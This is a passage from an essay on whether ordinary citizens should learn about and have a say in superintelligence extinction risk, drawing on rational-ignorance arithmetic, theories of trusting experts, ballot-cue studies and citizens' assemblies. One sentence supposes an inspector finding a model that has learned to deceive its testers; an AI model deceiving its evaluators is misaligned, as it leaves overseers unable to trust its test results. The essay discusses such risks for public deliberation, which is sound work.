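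The essayist also thought that "a whole bunch of non-experts turning the debate political" would probably not help, "at least for now". American climate policy shows how this can go wrong. Once one party adopts a cause, the other party's politicians have a reason to oppose it, and many voters take their opinion from their own side. *On AI Doom* predicts the same for AI, with safety campaigners on the left, opponents of regulation on the right and little independent thought on either side. Polls can measure how far voters have split.

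However, the fear of making AI risk political is no longer a good reason for the public to keep quiet, because the issue is already political. Sirota complained to Shapira that the Trump administration was trying to deregulate AI and pre-empt other people's rules for it, and members of Congress now argue about superintelligence. If lay people stay out of the debate, they will leave it to politicians and lobbyists. Becoming partisan also may not hurt a cause more than staying obscure would. Action on climate change has determined opponents in American politics, but there are also laws, treaties and government departments devoted to it.

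The essay's advice about money has held up better. A charity that hands out malaria nets can count them, and researchers have measured how many deaths the nets prevent. A nontechnical donor can't tell whether a research group is making AI safer, and perhaps nobody can. *Don't Look Up* therefore recommends giving to global health or poverty relief, and leaving AI safety to the "crypto millionaires". The last suggestion turned out badly when FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had become one of the field's large donors, went bankrupt in November 2022.

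*All of Dawn Drescher's Comments + Replies* describes GiveWiki, which ranked AI safety projects in 2023 to help small donors choose between them. The site's top donors were those who had made early, large grants to projects that later turned out well, and their support helped determine how other projects ranked. Someone with $100 and no technical knowledge could then follow the donors with the best record. The idea is sensible, but somebody still has to judge which projects turned out well, and that is the hard part in AI safety because a research group can't show that it prevented an extinction.

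A result that can be checked isn't necessarily large, though. If extinction is at all likely and a research group makes it slightly less so, the group may do far more good than the nets, even though the donor will never know. The essayist's advice therefore suits donors who want to be confident that they helped, but a donor who is willing to gamble has a reason to ignore it.

### Three days of food and water

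The essayist's last premise concerns private preparation. A household can store three days of food and water for an earthquake or a cyberattack, but if a rogue superintelligence gets loose, *Don't Look Up* warns, "the game is over". This is still true, because stored supplies are no help against something that can outthink everyone on Earth.

However, people's inability to prepare for the danger themselves is a poor reason to ignore it beforehand, because it leaves public action as the only option. That inability means a waitress shouldn't spend money on a bunker, but it has no bearing on how she should vote. No household can prepare for a large comet either, which is why the film's astronomers want governments to deflect it.

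People can prepare for outcomes they might survive. arisAlexis assumes for the sake of argument that the public can't influence the outcome, and still gives several reasons for people to know that superintelligence is coming. They could look after their health, in the hope of living until AI finds a way to stop ageing. They could buy shares or land, which might hold their value when wages don't. They could practise imagining the loss of the people they love, as the Stoics did. They might also be less likely to freeze as some inhabitants of Pompeii did, watching the eruption when they could have run for the sea.

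Some of this advice is safer than the rest if the singularity never comes. People who quit smoking because of it will have lost nothing, as arisAlexis points out. But the same post tells young adults that they won't get a pension and needn't work overtime for a promotion, shortly before recommending that people invest. Anyone who stops saving because they expect the singularity could be poor at seventy.

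None of this helps with extinction. When a commenter objected that the post had left out the chance of everyone dying, arisAlexis replied that knowing about it adds nothing for a person who can't change the course of events, short of a worldwide revolt against the AI labs. So arisAlexis, who wants to tell everybody about superintelligence, agrees with the essayist on this point.

The essayist was also reassuring about work, but that argument now looks weak. The essayist argued that technology has already made a waitress's skills obsolete, so lawyers, truck drivers and financial modellers should worry about machine learning and she shouldn't. New technology would help her because she "can only go up the economic ladder". But a cashier can lose her job to a self-service checkout, and lawyers who lose their own jobs may apply for hers. According to Qureshi, the podcast's guest asked AI researchers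 what a normal 17-year-old should do, and almost all of them had no idea and didn't expect many jobs to be left. If they are right, the waitress is in no less danger than the lawyer, and she probably has smaller savings.

### What a voter gains by studying

Even where a waitress could do something about AI, she might reasonably decide not to find out what. This would be rational ignorance, which means not learning about a public question because one person's knowledge is so unlikely to change the outcome that learning isn't worth the effort. The economist Anthony Downs set out the reasoning in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). His argument doesn't assume that voters are stupid or lazy. A waitress may spend a weekend comparing second-hand cars because she will drive the one she picks, but a weekend comparing candidates' policies on AI will almost certainly not change who governs.

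An example with invented numbers shows how small the reward for studying AI is. Suppose an election will decide between two AI policies, and one extra vote has a 1 in 10 million chance (p) of changing the result. The better policy is worth $1,000 (b) to each of 300 million people (N). A voter who knows nothing about AI picks the better policy half the time, and studying raises that chance (r) from 0.5 to 0.55.

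A vote for the better policy is worth p × b to her on average. A vote for the worse one costs her the same amount, because it might tip the election the wrong way. She casts a good vote with probability r and a bad one with probability 1 − r, so her vote is worth

p × b × r − p × b × (1 − r) = p × b × (2r − 1)

If she hasn't studied, r is 0.5 and her vote is worth nothing, because it is as likely to do harm as good. If she has studied, her vote is worth one ten-millionth of $1,000, multiplied by 0.1. That is $0.00001, or a thousandth of a cent, which is too little for anyone to give up a weekend to study.

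However, her vote affects everyone else too. Multiplying by N gives a gain of $3,000 for the whole population, which might well be worth her time. *On AI Doom* describes spending much of a couple of weeks reading the arguments and watching debates. If that took sixty hours, $3,000 comes to $50 an hour. Most waitresses earn less than that, but a waitress keeps her wages, and almost all of this $3,000 would go to strangers. So it can be in her own interest to stay ignorant, even though it would be good of her to study for everyone's sake.

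Even the threat of extinction doesn't make studying worthwhile for a selfish voter. Suppose that the better policy lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point. If preventing a person's death is worth about $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use, then b is $100,000. The voter's own gain from studying is still only a tenth of a cent, though the gain to everyone rises to $300,000.

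These totals depend on whether studying makes her any better at choosing. If r stays at 0.5, then 2r − 1 is zero, and so is the total, even with 300 million people. The total can also be negative. If a misleading video lowers r to 0.45, her studying costs everyone $3,000 in the first version of the example and $300,000 in the second.

The essayist's point about experts applies here too, because if they don't know which policy is better, a waitress could perfectly understand everything they have written and still be no better at voting. But when the stakes are this high, even a very small improvement would justify her time. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.5002 would be worth $1,200 to the population, which covers sixty hours at $20 an hour. It would be surprising if sixty hours of honest reading made no difference, but she can't easily tell whether the reading has moved her slightly towards the better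 policy or slightly away from it.

The example leaves out the candidates' other policies, which may lead her to vote as she would have done anyway, even after weeks of studying AI. It also considers only one voter at a time, but if a million people watch the same misleading video, their mistakes don't cancel out. She may not need sixty hours, though, because she picks up some information from the news or at work without trying, and ten minutes with a well-informed friend might raise r as much as a fortnight of reading. In the 1920s, the journalist Walter Lippmann doubted that citizens could study every public question for themselves.

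Downs also saw that some people have strong reasons to be well informed. A company whose profits depend on a rule will study it closely and send someone to argue about it, while a customer who would lose a few dollars by the same rule won't even hear of it. This helps to explain why lobbyists would decide whatever the public ignores, as Hibbard feared. Each waitress is right that her own study hardly matters, so rational ignorance is a good excuse for any one person. But it is a bad thing to recommend to a whole country, because if everyone acts on it, the AI companies will have the most say over the rules for AI.

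The argument is also about learning rather than worry. Worry makes the voter in the example lose sleep whether or not her vote improves.

### Panic and despair

If worrying about AI does a waitress no good, it might seem kinder not to tell her about the risk. Some people who work on AI risk have thought that speaking bluntly about it would do more harm than good. arisAlexis mostly favours telling everyone, but warns that some people would become very anxious. Others might revolt on learning that companies in San Francisco or secret laboratories in China were changing the world without asking them, and might vote reckless leaders into power.

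The evidence on panic is fairly reassuring. The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli, who studied disasters for decades, found that people caught in them seldom panic and usually help one another. A warning about superintelligence seems even less likely to make people flee, since there is nowhere safer to go. People who come to arisAlexis's discussion groups have no trouble with the idea of losing their jobs to AI, but they laugh nervously when the conversation turns to living for hundreds of years.

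Despair is more worrying. A student who is certain that the world will end in five years may see no point in training as a nurse, and an angrier person may turn to violence. Telling people that everyone will die and that they can do nothing about it seems likely to cause both. Giving them something to do probably helps. During the Cold War, parents knew that a nuclear war could kill their children, and some campaigned against nuclear tests. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. Many people were badly frightened in those years, but it's hard to believe they would have been better off not knowing about the bomb.

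Besides the danger of frightened voters, arisAlexis fears that the wrong politicians will come to believe in the power of AI and race to get it first, which could lead to war. This was a good reason for caution when few politicians had heard of superintelligence, but it is a much weaker one in late 2026, when the heads of AI companies talk about it in public and governments can hear them.

How much to tell people may depend on how soon the change will come. If it is coming tomorrow, arisAlexis writes, everyone needs to know today, but if it is fifty years away, they don't. This makes sense if the aim is to spare people decades of worry, but it is nearly backwards as a guide to public action. A warning fifty years ahead leaves time for research, laws and treaties, while a warning on the last day only causes distress.

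Not expecting someone to worry is also different from deciding that she mustn't know. A good doctor tells a patient about her tumour without expecting her to read the research on it. *Don't Look Up* doesn't suggest hiding anything from the waitress, only that she can spend her time better. The panic argument is much more presumptuous, because it requires someone else to decide what she can bear. It is also too late to hide the risk, because *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is already in bookshops.

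### Present harms and future ones

Another objection is that people should worry instead about what AI is doing now. An older guide to machine learning for non-experts, which HuffPost republished from Quora, told readers they could stop worrying about superintelligence. It said there were already enough real dangers, from evil human beings to biased machine-learning models.

The argument became sharper in May 2023, when hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. On the website fast.ai, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the computer scientists Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan replied that the greatest dangers of a technology usually come from the people who control it. Several signatories ran AI companies, and the rules they proposed might strengthen their own position. On this view, talk of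 extinction takes up attention and also makes the companies look like guardians against a future danger, when the public ought to be watching them now.

The blogger Scott Alexander had already answered a similar argument by the economist Daron Acemoglu with a parody. Climate change is contributing to hurricanes and wildfires today, Alexander wrote, so obviously nobody needs to worry about famine in 2100. In a comment reprinted in *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, Eugene Norman objected that the comparison fails because future climate change is more of what is already happening, whereas today's AI might never lead to superintelligence. Norman was sure that it wouldn't, because nothing in the algorithms becomes self-aware.

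Norman was right to look for a difference, but self-awareness was the wrong one, since a machine could be dangerous without it. The better question is whether today's systems are leading to more capable ones. A sceptic could reasonably doubt this in 2021, when Norman was writing, but it is harder to doubt now that AI companies use their current models to build the next ones.

Some people still hold Norman's view. In *Bad Criticism of LLMs (not AI)* (May 2026), a blogger wrote that true AI, meaning a computer with the mental capacity of a household pet, doesn't exist and that nobody has a good plan for building it. The blogger thought we were much further from it than we were from the Moon in 1962. Since the Moon landing came seven years later, that would put AI with the mind of a cat well into the 2030s. This is a strange standard, because although a cat may have abilities that today's systems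 lack, an AI doesn't need them to do AI research.

The same blogger wanted people to put the most effort into the biggest problems, which is sensible but doesn't settle which problems are biggest. A 1% chance that everyone dies is, on average, as bad as 80 million deaths. People can ignore the risk if they think the chance is one in a billion, but not if they think it is one in a hundred.

The distraction argument also assumes that concern is limited, so people who worry more about extinction must worry less about something else. That may be true of a newspaper's front page or a legislature's timetable. It is less obviously true of a person, who may become more interested in everything else AI does after reading about extinction. Some experimenters have tested this. If concern is limited, headlines about biased hiring software would also distract people from extinction.

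In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and another computer scientist, Sayash Kapoor, made a stronger case that doesn't need this assumption. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, while companies and public services slowly learn to use it and people remain in control. They object both to the attention superintelligence gets and to some of the remedies for it. If a government allows only a few trusted organisations to build powerful AI, those organisations become more powerful, and everyone else depends on them never making a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient, with many people able to study AI and defend themselves against its misuse.

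This is a serious objection to Hibbard's strict version, in which a single government project would build the machines. It has less force against rules that would help with both kinds of danger. An inspector who can examine a company's models might find that one of them discriminates against job applicants and that another has learned to deceive its testers. But some choices won't suit everyone. Having only a few closely watched developers is justified if superintelligence is likely to kill everybody, but otherwise the public would be giving those developers enormous power for no benefit.

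*Don't Look Up* would have the waitress forget about machine learning, apart from any chance to profit from it, and campaign about carbon or medicine. But if AI is a normal technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, she has good reason to take an interest in it, as workers did in factory machinery. She might want to know whether software sets her shifts, whether her employer can use it to watch her, and what happens to her tips when a customer orders through a machine. She could have strong, well-informed opinions about all of these without having heard of the singularity.

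## The case that citizens should judge values and experts, not the theory

One position falls between Hibbard's demands on the public and the advice to leave superintelligence to specialists. It holds that a waitress doesn't have to be able to explain an intelligence explosion, but she should have a say in which risks are worth taking, and she can work out which experts deserve her trust. The idea is much older than the debate about AI.

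### Lippmann's spectator and Dewey's shoe

In *Public Opinion* (1922) and *The Phantom Public* (1925), Lippmann attacked the ideal of the "omnicompetent" citizen, who has a sound opinion on every public question. He said nobody lives up to it. Although following public affairs was his main occupation, he couldn't find the time to do what democratic theory expected of him. He compared the ordinary citizen to a deaf spectator in the back row.

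Lippmann gave the public a small role. When the people dealing with a problem can't settle it among themselves, the public can back one side, judging by outward signs such as which side is willing to let others investigate its claims. He thought public debate was useful mainly for helping listeners spot the partisans, and he didn't expect it to show them who was right.

The philosopher John Dewey accepted much of this diagnosis but replied in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) that experts who govern by themselves become a class with its own interests and lose touch with the needs they are meant to serve. He wrote that the person wearing a shoe knows where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. In his view, citizens must therefore be able to judge what the results of investigations mean for their common concerns, but they don't have to carry out the investigations themselves.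 He wanted better education and public discussion to help them make these judgments.

Dewey's point that the wearer knows best where the shoe pinches applies well to the AI that sets a waitress's shifts, because she finds out what is wrong with it by working under it. A superintelligence might not harm anyone until it was too late to stop it. To judge that risk, she would have to rely on forecasts by people who know more than she does, which puts her closer to Lippmann's deaf spectator in the back row.

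### Tests for choosing between experts

Suppose a citizen hears one professor say that AI could kill everyone and another say that this is nonsense. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how someone in her position could reasonably trust one over the other without becoming an expert herself. Much of what the professors say will be "esoteric", meaning she can't check it. But she can find out about their credentials, past successes and interests, how many colleagues agree with them, and how well they deal with each other's arguments.

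Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, turned tests like these into checklists for anyone with a high-school education and web access. She tried them on climate change. A simple search led her to a Wikipedia article describing a survey of the research literature, in which 75% of papers accepted that humans were warming the planet, 25% took no position and none rejected the idea. Anderson concluded that Americans who doubted the consensus could check it but were not inclined to, partly because of irresponsible media and partly because they mixed mostly with people from their own party.

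The same tests work less well on extinction from AI. Anderson ranks credentials from lay people, through scientists in other fields, to leaders who have won major prizes in the field, but people in that top rank disagree about this risk. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could wipe out humanity, while LeCun told the BBC in 2023 that the idea of AI taking over the world was ridiculous.

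It is also unclear which field of expertise is relevant. Someone can know a great deal about training neural networks without knowing whether people could control a machine far cleverer than themselves, and nobody has ever studied such a machine. In 2003, someone judging by credentials would have backed the wrong person on at least one question. Hibbard was a university computer scientist and Yudkowsky had no degree, but Hibbard later gave up the goal they had argued about.

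Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence for judging experts. Today only someone with special knowledge can say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't. Nobody can build such a record on human extinction, because no one would be left to check a correct prediction.

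The waitress can look at smaller forecasts instead. In January 2022 LeCun said that a language model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By the end of the year, chatbots could explain this. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would do the job better within five years. Five years later, hospitals were still short of radiologists. The two forecasts were wrong in opposite directions, and both were about what AI can do. Someone could be excellent at predicting that and still be wrong about whether AI will kill people.

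Interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A patient who reads a favourable company-funded study knows which way the funding may have biased it. With AI, the direction of bias is unclear. A company leader who plays down the danger may be trying to avoid regulation, while critics suspect those who play it up of marketing or of wanting rules that suit them. Charities that warn about extinction also raise money from people who fear it.

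Citizens may do better to look for experts who have made sacrifices to say what they think. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about the dangers of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. Sacrifices like these are good evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be wrong, and LeCun, who disagrees with them about the danger, is probably sincere too.

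Goldman worried more about biases shared by a whole field, because an outsider can hardly detect them. A poll of AI safety researchers will find a lot of worry, because people who think superintelligence is impossible seldom spend their careers trying to make it safe. A poll of AI developers will probably find less, since those who think AI will kill everyone may be reluctant to build it.

### Counting heads

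For Anderson, agreement among experts settled the matter of climate change. The closest equivalent to her literature survey for AI is a late 2023 poll of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, was about 5%. Depending on the wording of the question, 38% to 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10% or more. Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report, which resembles the climate panel's reports and records wide disagreement among experts about whether people will lose control of AI.

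A larger number of experts on one side may not mean much. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. To see why the followers add nothing, take an expert X who believes some claim. How far this should move a listener depends on a ratio:

P(X believes it, if it is true) / P(X believes it, if it is false)

If X would believe the claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, the ratio is 4. A listener who started at even odds should now think the claim 80% likely. When a second expert, Y, agrees, the listener multiplies by another ratio:

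P(Y believes it, if X does and it is true) / P(Y believes it, if X does and it is false)

If Y is as reliable as X and has looked into the matter separately, this ratio is also 4, and the listener's confidence should rise to about 94%. If Y copies X every time, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the listener's confidence should stay at 80%. The ratio is also 1 if Y goes along with X only 40% of the time, provided that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong.

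In *When experts disagree*, David Coady objects that Goldman's principle is not always true, because a follower may have chosen the guru well. If Y picked X out of a hundred possible gurus because X kept being right, Y's choice is some evidence in X's favour.

Many of the people who warn about extinction have read the same few books and posted on the same forums, so a thousand of them may provide much less evidence than a thousand people who formed their opinions separately. The same goes for sceptics who trained in the same laboratories. But Goldman also gives weight to the agreement of someone who has listened to another person's reasons and looked for mistakes in them. Hinton and Bengio had worked on neural networks for decades before they became publicly alarmed in 2023, so it would be unfair to count them as Yudkowsky's followers.

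Anderson advises lay people to suspend judgment until the experts reach a consensus. This is sensible for most scientific questions, but it can mislead someone who has to act. People can suspend judgment about whether AI will kill everyone without treating the chance as zero. If half the engineers who inspected a bridge thought it might collapse, a bus driver could take another road without deciding which half was right. The other road may be long, and avoiding superintelligence could mean giving up cures for diseases. But continuing to develop AI is also a decision, so waiting for a consensus gives the developers what they want in the meantime.

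### Whether they answer their critics

Anderson's last group of tests concerns whether experts hold themselves accountable to other experts. In her example, someone who rejects evolution says there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist describes a line of fossils leading from a four-legged animal to the modern whale, and the denier repeats the original claim. A listener who knows nothing about whales can tell that the denier hasn't answered the palaeontologist.

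The test works well for spotting people who ignore objections, but not people who answer them badly. Anderson admits that the denier could have given a false reply of the right form by calling two of the fossils reptiles. Hibbard passed the test in 2003 when he answered Yudkowsky's point about mannequins with his comparison to a baby. A lay reader would have seen a thoughtful answer, and would have needed to understand the theory to see what was wrong with it.

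Goldman also suggests asking who is doing better in the argument. If one expert rebuts every point and the other can't rebut any, the first probably knows more. He warns against being impressed by quick, smooth answers, because lawyers can coach a witness to give them. In the AI dispute, both sides have had years of practice and have replies to each other's arguments.

Anderson also counts it against scientists if they go to the press before putting their case to other experts. AI companies announce many of their results on their own websites, and Yudkowsky and Soares made their case in a book for general readers. Applied strictly, her test would disqualify a large part of the field.

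The tests can tell a lay person about the state of the dispute. Goldman separates a field's primary questions, such as whether AI will cause extinction, from secondary ones about the evidence and what prominent researchers make of it. The waitress could establish in an afternoon of searching online that leading scientists take the danger seriously and that others of equal standing don't. That would be enough to reject both "no real scientist believes this" and "everyone who understands AI agrees that we are doomed". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more pessimistic about whether people faced with conflicting experts can reliably get from doubt to a better-justified judgment. That pessimism looks right for the primary question about AI.

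### Voting by shortcut

Voters often decide without expert arguments, by copying somebody they trust or doing the opposite of what somebody they distrust wants. The political scientist Arthur Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, tested how well this works. In November 1988, Californians voted on five complicated, competing proposals to reform insurance. Consumer Watchdog, the group behind one of them, Proposition 103, describes in *Insurance Reform in California* how insurers put up rival measures, including one with clauses that would cancel 103's reforms. The campaigns spent more than $80 million in total, and insurers put some of their money through organisations that sounded like consumer groups.

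Lupia surveyed a few hundred Los Angeles voters as they left the polls. He asked them what each proposal would do, such as whether it would limit lawyers' fees, and sorted them into those who knew a lot and those who knew little. He also asked whether they knew the insurance industry's position. The table shows how much the votes of people who knew little differed from those of people who knew both the details and the industry's position.

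| Proposal | Main backer | Gap if they knew the industry's position | Gap if they didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Trial lawyers | 0.5 points | 28 points |
| 101 | An insurance company | 2 points | 8 points |
| 103 | Consumer groups and Ralph Nader | 0.6 points | 49 points |
| 104 | Insurers | 0 points | 18 points |
| 106 | Insurers | 2 points | 35 points |

Knowing one fact about the insurance industry therefore helped these voters almost as much as knowing the proposals in detail. Only Proposition 103 passed, with 51% of the vote, even though its opponents had spent more than twenty times as much as its supporters. The Los Angeles Times' *Head-On Voter Collision Totals Special Interests* took the result to mean that voters hated insurance companies even more than they despised lawyers.

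Lupia's scoring makes the result look a little neater than it is. The quiz gave people credit for leaving a box blank when the right answer was "no", and someone who guessed at random had almost an even chance of counting as well informed. If blanks earn nothing and wrong answers lose a point, the gaps for voters who knew the industry's position grow to between 3 and 8 points, still much smaller than the gaps of 11 to 36 points for voters who didn't.

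Later studies have found weaker effects. Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins, in *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, surveyed 1,002 San Diego voters in 2008 about a proposal to make utilities get half their power from renewable sources. People who knew that the utilities opposed it were no more likely to vote in line with their own stated preferences than people who knew nothing about it, and most voters in every group did so. Burnett and McCubbins (2013), in *When Common Wisdom Is Neither Common Nor Wisdom*, looked at three more ballot measures and found that endorsements made a significant difference in only seven of fifteen tests, though some of those differences were large.

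Part of the explanation may be that good cues are rare. Michael Kang (2003) blamed voters' confusion about ballot measures on a shortage of cues, since measures, unlike candidates, have no party label. Lupia (1991) had already shown in his dissertation, *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes*, that rational voters without credible cues can choose the outcome they like least. Well-funded groups can take advantage of this.

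### Whether AI has an insurance industry

*The Democratic Dilemma* (Lupia 2004) sets out a mathematical model that Lupia and Mathew McCubbins used to work out what conditions a source must meet for its cue to work. In the model, a speaker who may be lying tells a listener that one option is better or worse than another. The listener has a reason to believe this only if she thinks the speaker more likely than not wants the same outcome as she does, and that there is some chance the speaker knows which option is better. If she doubts the speaker's motives, shared interests can be replaced by a penalty for lying, a way to check the claim, or some effort or expense the speaker had to take on to make it.

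Few sources of advice about AI meet both conditions. Engineers at AI companies know a lot, but many of them will get rich if development continues. The unions and churches that have signed declarations about AI probably want what their members want, but they know little more about superintelligence than their members do. Penalties for lying don't help much, because nobody can prove that a forecast of extinction was a lie. The costly actions of people like Hinton and Kokotajlo come closest to what the model requires.

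Lupia also recommends looking at who funds a campaign. In *Are the State's Voters Up to the Task?*, a newspaper article about a later California election, Lupia wrote that voters do better when they can easily see this and when many endorsers compete for their attention. AI politics has many known funders and endorsers. Leading the Future, a political fund that started in 2025 with more than $100 million, has money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, and it opposes strict state regulation. But in 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Voters in 1988 could ask what the insurers wanted and vote the other way, but voters who try this with the AI industry will find that it funds both sides.

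She can still learn from the split. If a candidate has Leading the Future's support, she can guess how that candidate will vote on regulation without reading any bills. But this kind of cue helps her find a candidate who agrees with her only if she already knows roughly what she wants. Lupia counts voters as competent if they choose as they would have chosen with more information. That standard is fair for car insurance, where well-informed voters mostly knew which proposal suited them, but even the best-informed people can't tell which policy on superintelligence would keep them alive.

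### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

In the argument so far, experts have the knowledge and the public has to decide whom to believe. The deficit model goes further, holding that the public disagrees with experts because it lacks facts, and that supplying them will bring agreement. Sociologists of science have criticised this model since the 1980s. One of them, Brian Wynne, found the best-known counterexample among sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England.

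In May 1986, rain brought radioactive caesium from Chernobyl down on the Cumbrian hills. The government banned the sale and slaughter of sheep there in June, and said the ban would last three weeks. Its scientists expected the contamination to fall quickly because they relied on studies of clay soils, which hold on to caesium and keep it out of plants. But the soils in the hills are acid and peaty, so the grass kept taking up caesium and the sheep kept eating the grass. The government didn't lift the last restrictions until 2012.

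Wynne interviewed the farmers and found that they knew things the scientists needed to know. In one experiment, scientists fenced sheep into plots to test whether a mineral spread on the ground would reduce contamination. The farmers warned that hill sheep do badly in enclosures, and the scientists later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason. The farmers also suspected that some of the caesium came from the nearby nuclear site, which had a serious fire in 1957. Officials blamed Chernobyl, but later measurements showed that a good part of it came from older sources.

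More information from the scientists would not have restored the farmers' trust, because some of that information was wrong. The farmers had in effect applied Goldman's test of track records. They remembered how secretive the authorities had been about the fire, and they watched one confident forecast after another fail. The scientists might have kept more of the farmers' trust by admitting how unsure they were.

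Both sides of the AI debate sometimes fall into the deficit model. Some people in the industry think the public fears AI because people don't understand it, and some campaigners think the public would demand a halt if they did. Wynne's study is a good reason to be suspicious of both views, but a weaker reason to think that lay people know something about superintelligence that researchers have missed. The farmers had spent their lives on those hills, while nobody has any experience of a superintelligence. The farmers' nearest equivalents today are the nurses, teachers and call-centre workers who see what current AI systems do when no engineer is watching.

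In *Citizen Participation and Environmental Risk* (1990), Daniel Fiorino, who worked at the US Environmental Protection Agency, gave a broader defence of lay participation. His substantive reason is that ordinary people notice problems and solutions that experts overlook, as the farmers did. His instrumental reason is that people are more likely to accept a decision if they had a part in it. This matters for AI because either choice could leave people much worse off. But a company could use a consultation to win approval for a decision it had already made. His normative reason is that people in a democracy have a right to influence decisions about the risks they face, whether or not their influence improves the result.

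Of these reasons, the normative one is the strongest for superintelligence. It resembles Hibbard's argument about the consent of the governed, and it doesn't depend on lay people having special insight into machines.

### How much risk of extinction is acceptable

If citizens are to judge values and experts are to judge facts, somebody has to decide which questions go to whom. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, a blog post from August, proposes a division for citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lot. Xiyue thinks an assembly is well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept for those values. It shouldn't try to diagnose a technical incident, because that takes speed and specialised knowledge and may involve information that is dangerous to share. In an emergency, Xiyue would have officials choose the response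 within limits that an assembly has set beforehand, and an assembly could later review whether they acted legitimately.

This division is sensible and agrees with Anderson's point that scientists have no special expertise in value judgments. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI. He may be better placed than a waitress to estimate that risk, but not to decide whether it is worth taking.

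Under Xiyue's division, the assembly decides what level of extinction risk is acceptable. Its members might start from existing rules, such as British safety regulators' limit of a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year for a member of the public exposed to an industrial hazard. If everyone on Earth faced that risk, about 800,000 people would die from it in an average year. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from being born, so the members might want a much stricter limit. How much those generations matter is a question of values.

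Suppose the assembly lets a company build a superintelligence only if the chance of extinction is below 1 in 10,000. Someone then has to estimate that chance. LeCun would presumably say the company can go ahead. The median researcher in the 2023 survey gave a figure 500 times the limit, and Yudkowsky would put it higher still. So whoever picks the expert decides whether the company has met the assembly's limit. Officials could make that choice quietly and still claim to be following the public's wishes.

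The assembly could prevent some of this by also deciding who has to prove what. It might require a company to convince an independent panel, or forbid anyone to proceed while more than a tenth of qualified researchers put the risk above the limit. Rules like these are value judgments about how to act when experts disagree, and the members can make them without knowing who is right. But they would need to know that the experts disagree and roughly why. The sceptics' estimates should count for less if they have not read the arguments than if they have read them and found a mistake.

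The members' values would also depend on facts. A man with an incurable disease may accept a 1% risk if AI could save him within five years, while a parent of small children may refuse it. Both might change their minds if they learned that waiting ten years would cut the risk to a tenth, or that waiting wouldn't reduce it at all. An assembly can give conditional answers, such as going ahead at once if delay wouldn't make AI safer and waiting if it would. But its members have to know which conditions to ask about, so they need to follow the core argument about the danger, even if they leave the probabilities to someone else.

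Emergency limits raise the same difficulty. An assembly could authorise officials to switch off a data centre for a week, but it would need technical advice on whether a week is long enough and whether any hospitals depend on the machines. Xiyue's line is therefore a good guide to who should have the last word on a question, but most of the important questions need both citizens and experts.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* leaves open whose support counts, and even a perfectly informed assembly would face that question. Xiyue's example of a successful assembly is the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, which worked out how France should meet its emissions target. A hundred and fifty French people can reasonably recommend what France should give up, but they can't accept a risk of death on behalf of people in Kenya, who would die too and couldn't have been selected for the assembly.

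## Whether people understand the risk: tests and experiments

A citizens' assembly that sets a limit on extinction risk needs members who can follow the core argument. In December 2022, commenters on *Let's think about slowing down AI* who had worked on that argument for years disagreed about how hard it is to follow. In the essay, Katja Grace of AI Impacts wondered why people who feared AI had made so little effort to slow it down.

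Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had left MIRI to return to academia, wrote that everyday people easily understand the argument that things smarter than us can outsmart us and cause us trouble. He had tried it on Uber drivers, academics in other fields and strangers at social events, and he found it odd that anyone thought outsiders needed long preparation to understand it. He suspected that his colleagues' low opinion of outsiders had pushed them towards drastic plans, such as having one group build a superintelligence and use it to stop everybody else. He had earlier suggested that AI companies show their most surprising systems to neutral, influential people, who could then help with regulation. A critic had asked why governments would act on such a demonstration when they hadn't even banned gain-of-function research.

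Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, replied that of course outsiders could recognise the danger. He worried about what they would do next, because many people who grasp how powerful AI could be go on to build it.

Another commenter agreed that the core argument is simple, and said it accounted for much of their own concern. But the commenter said listeners soon object that this won't happen in their lifetimes, that software can't affect the physical world, or that engineers could easily make the machine safe by doing one obvious thing. Answering these objections takes stranger arguments. The commenter added that it's also remarkably easy to convince people that aliens visit Earth regularly or that lottery tickets are worth buying. Since people can be persuaded of false claims as easily as true ones, a driver who agrees with the argument may still understand the threat poorly.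 As an example of the harm a poor understanding can do, the commenter cited OpenAI, whose founders feared AI and at first hoped to make it safer by giving it to everyone.

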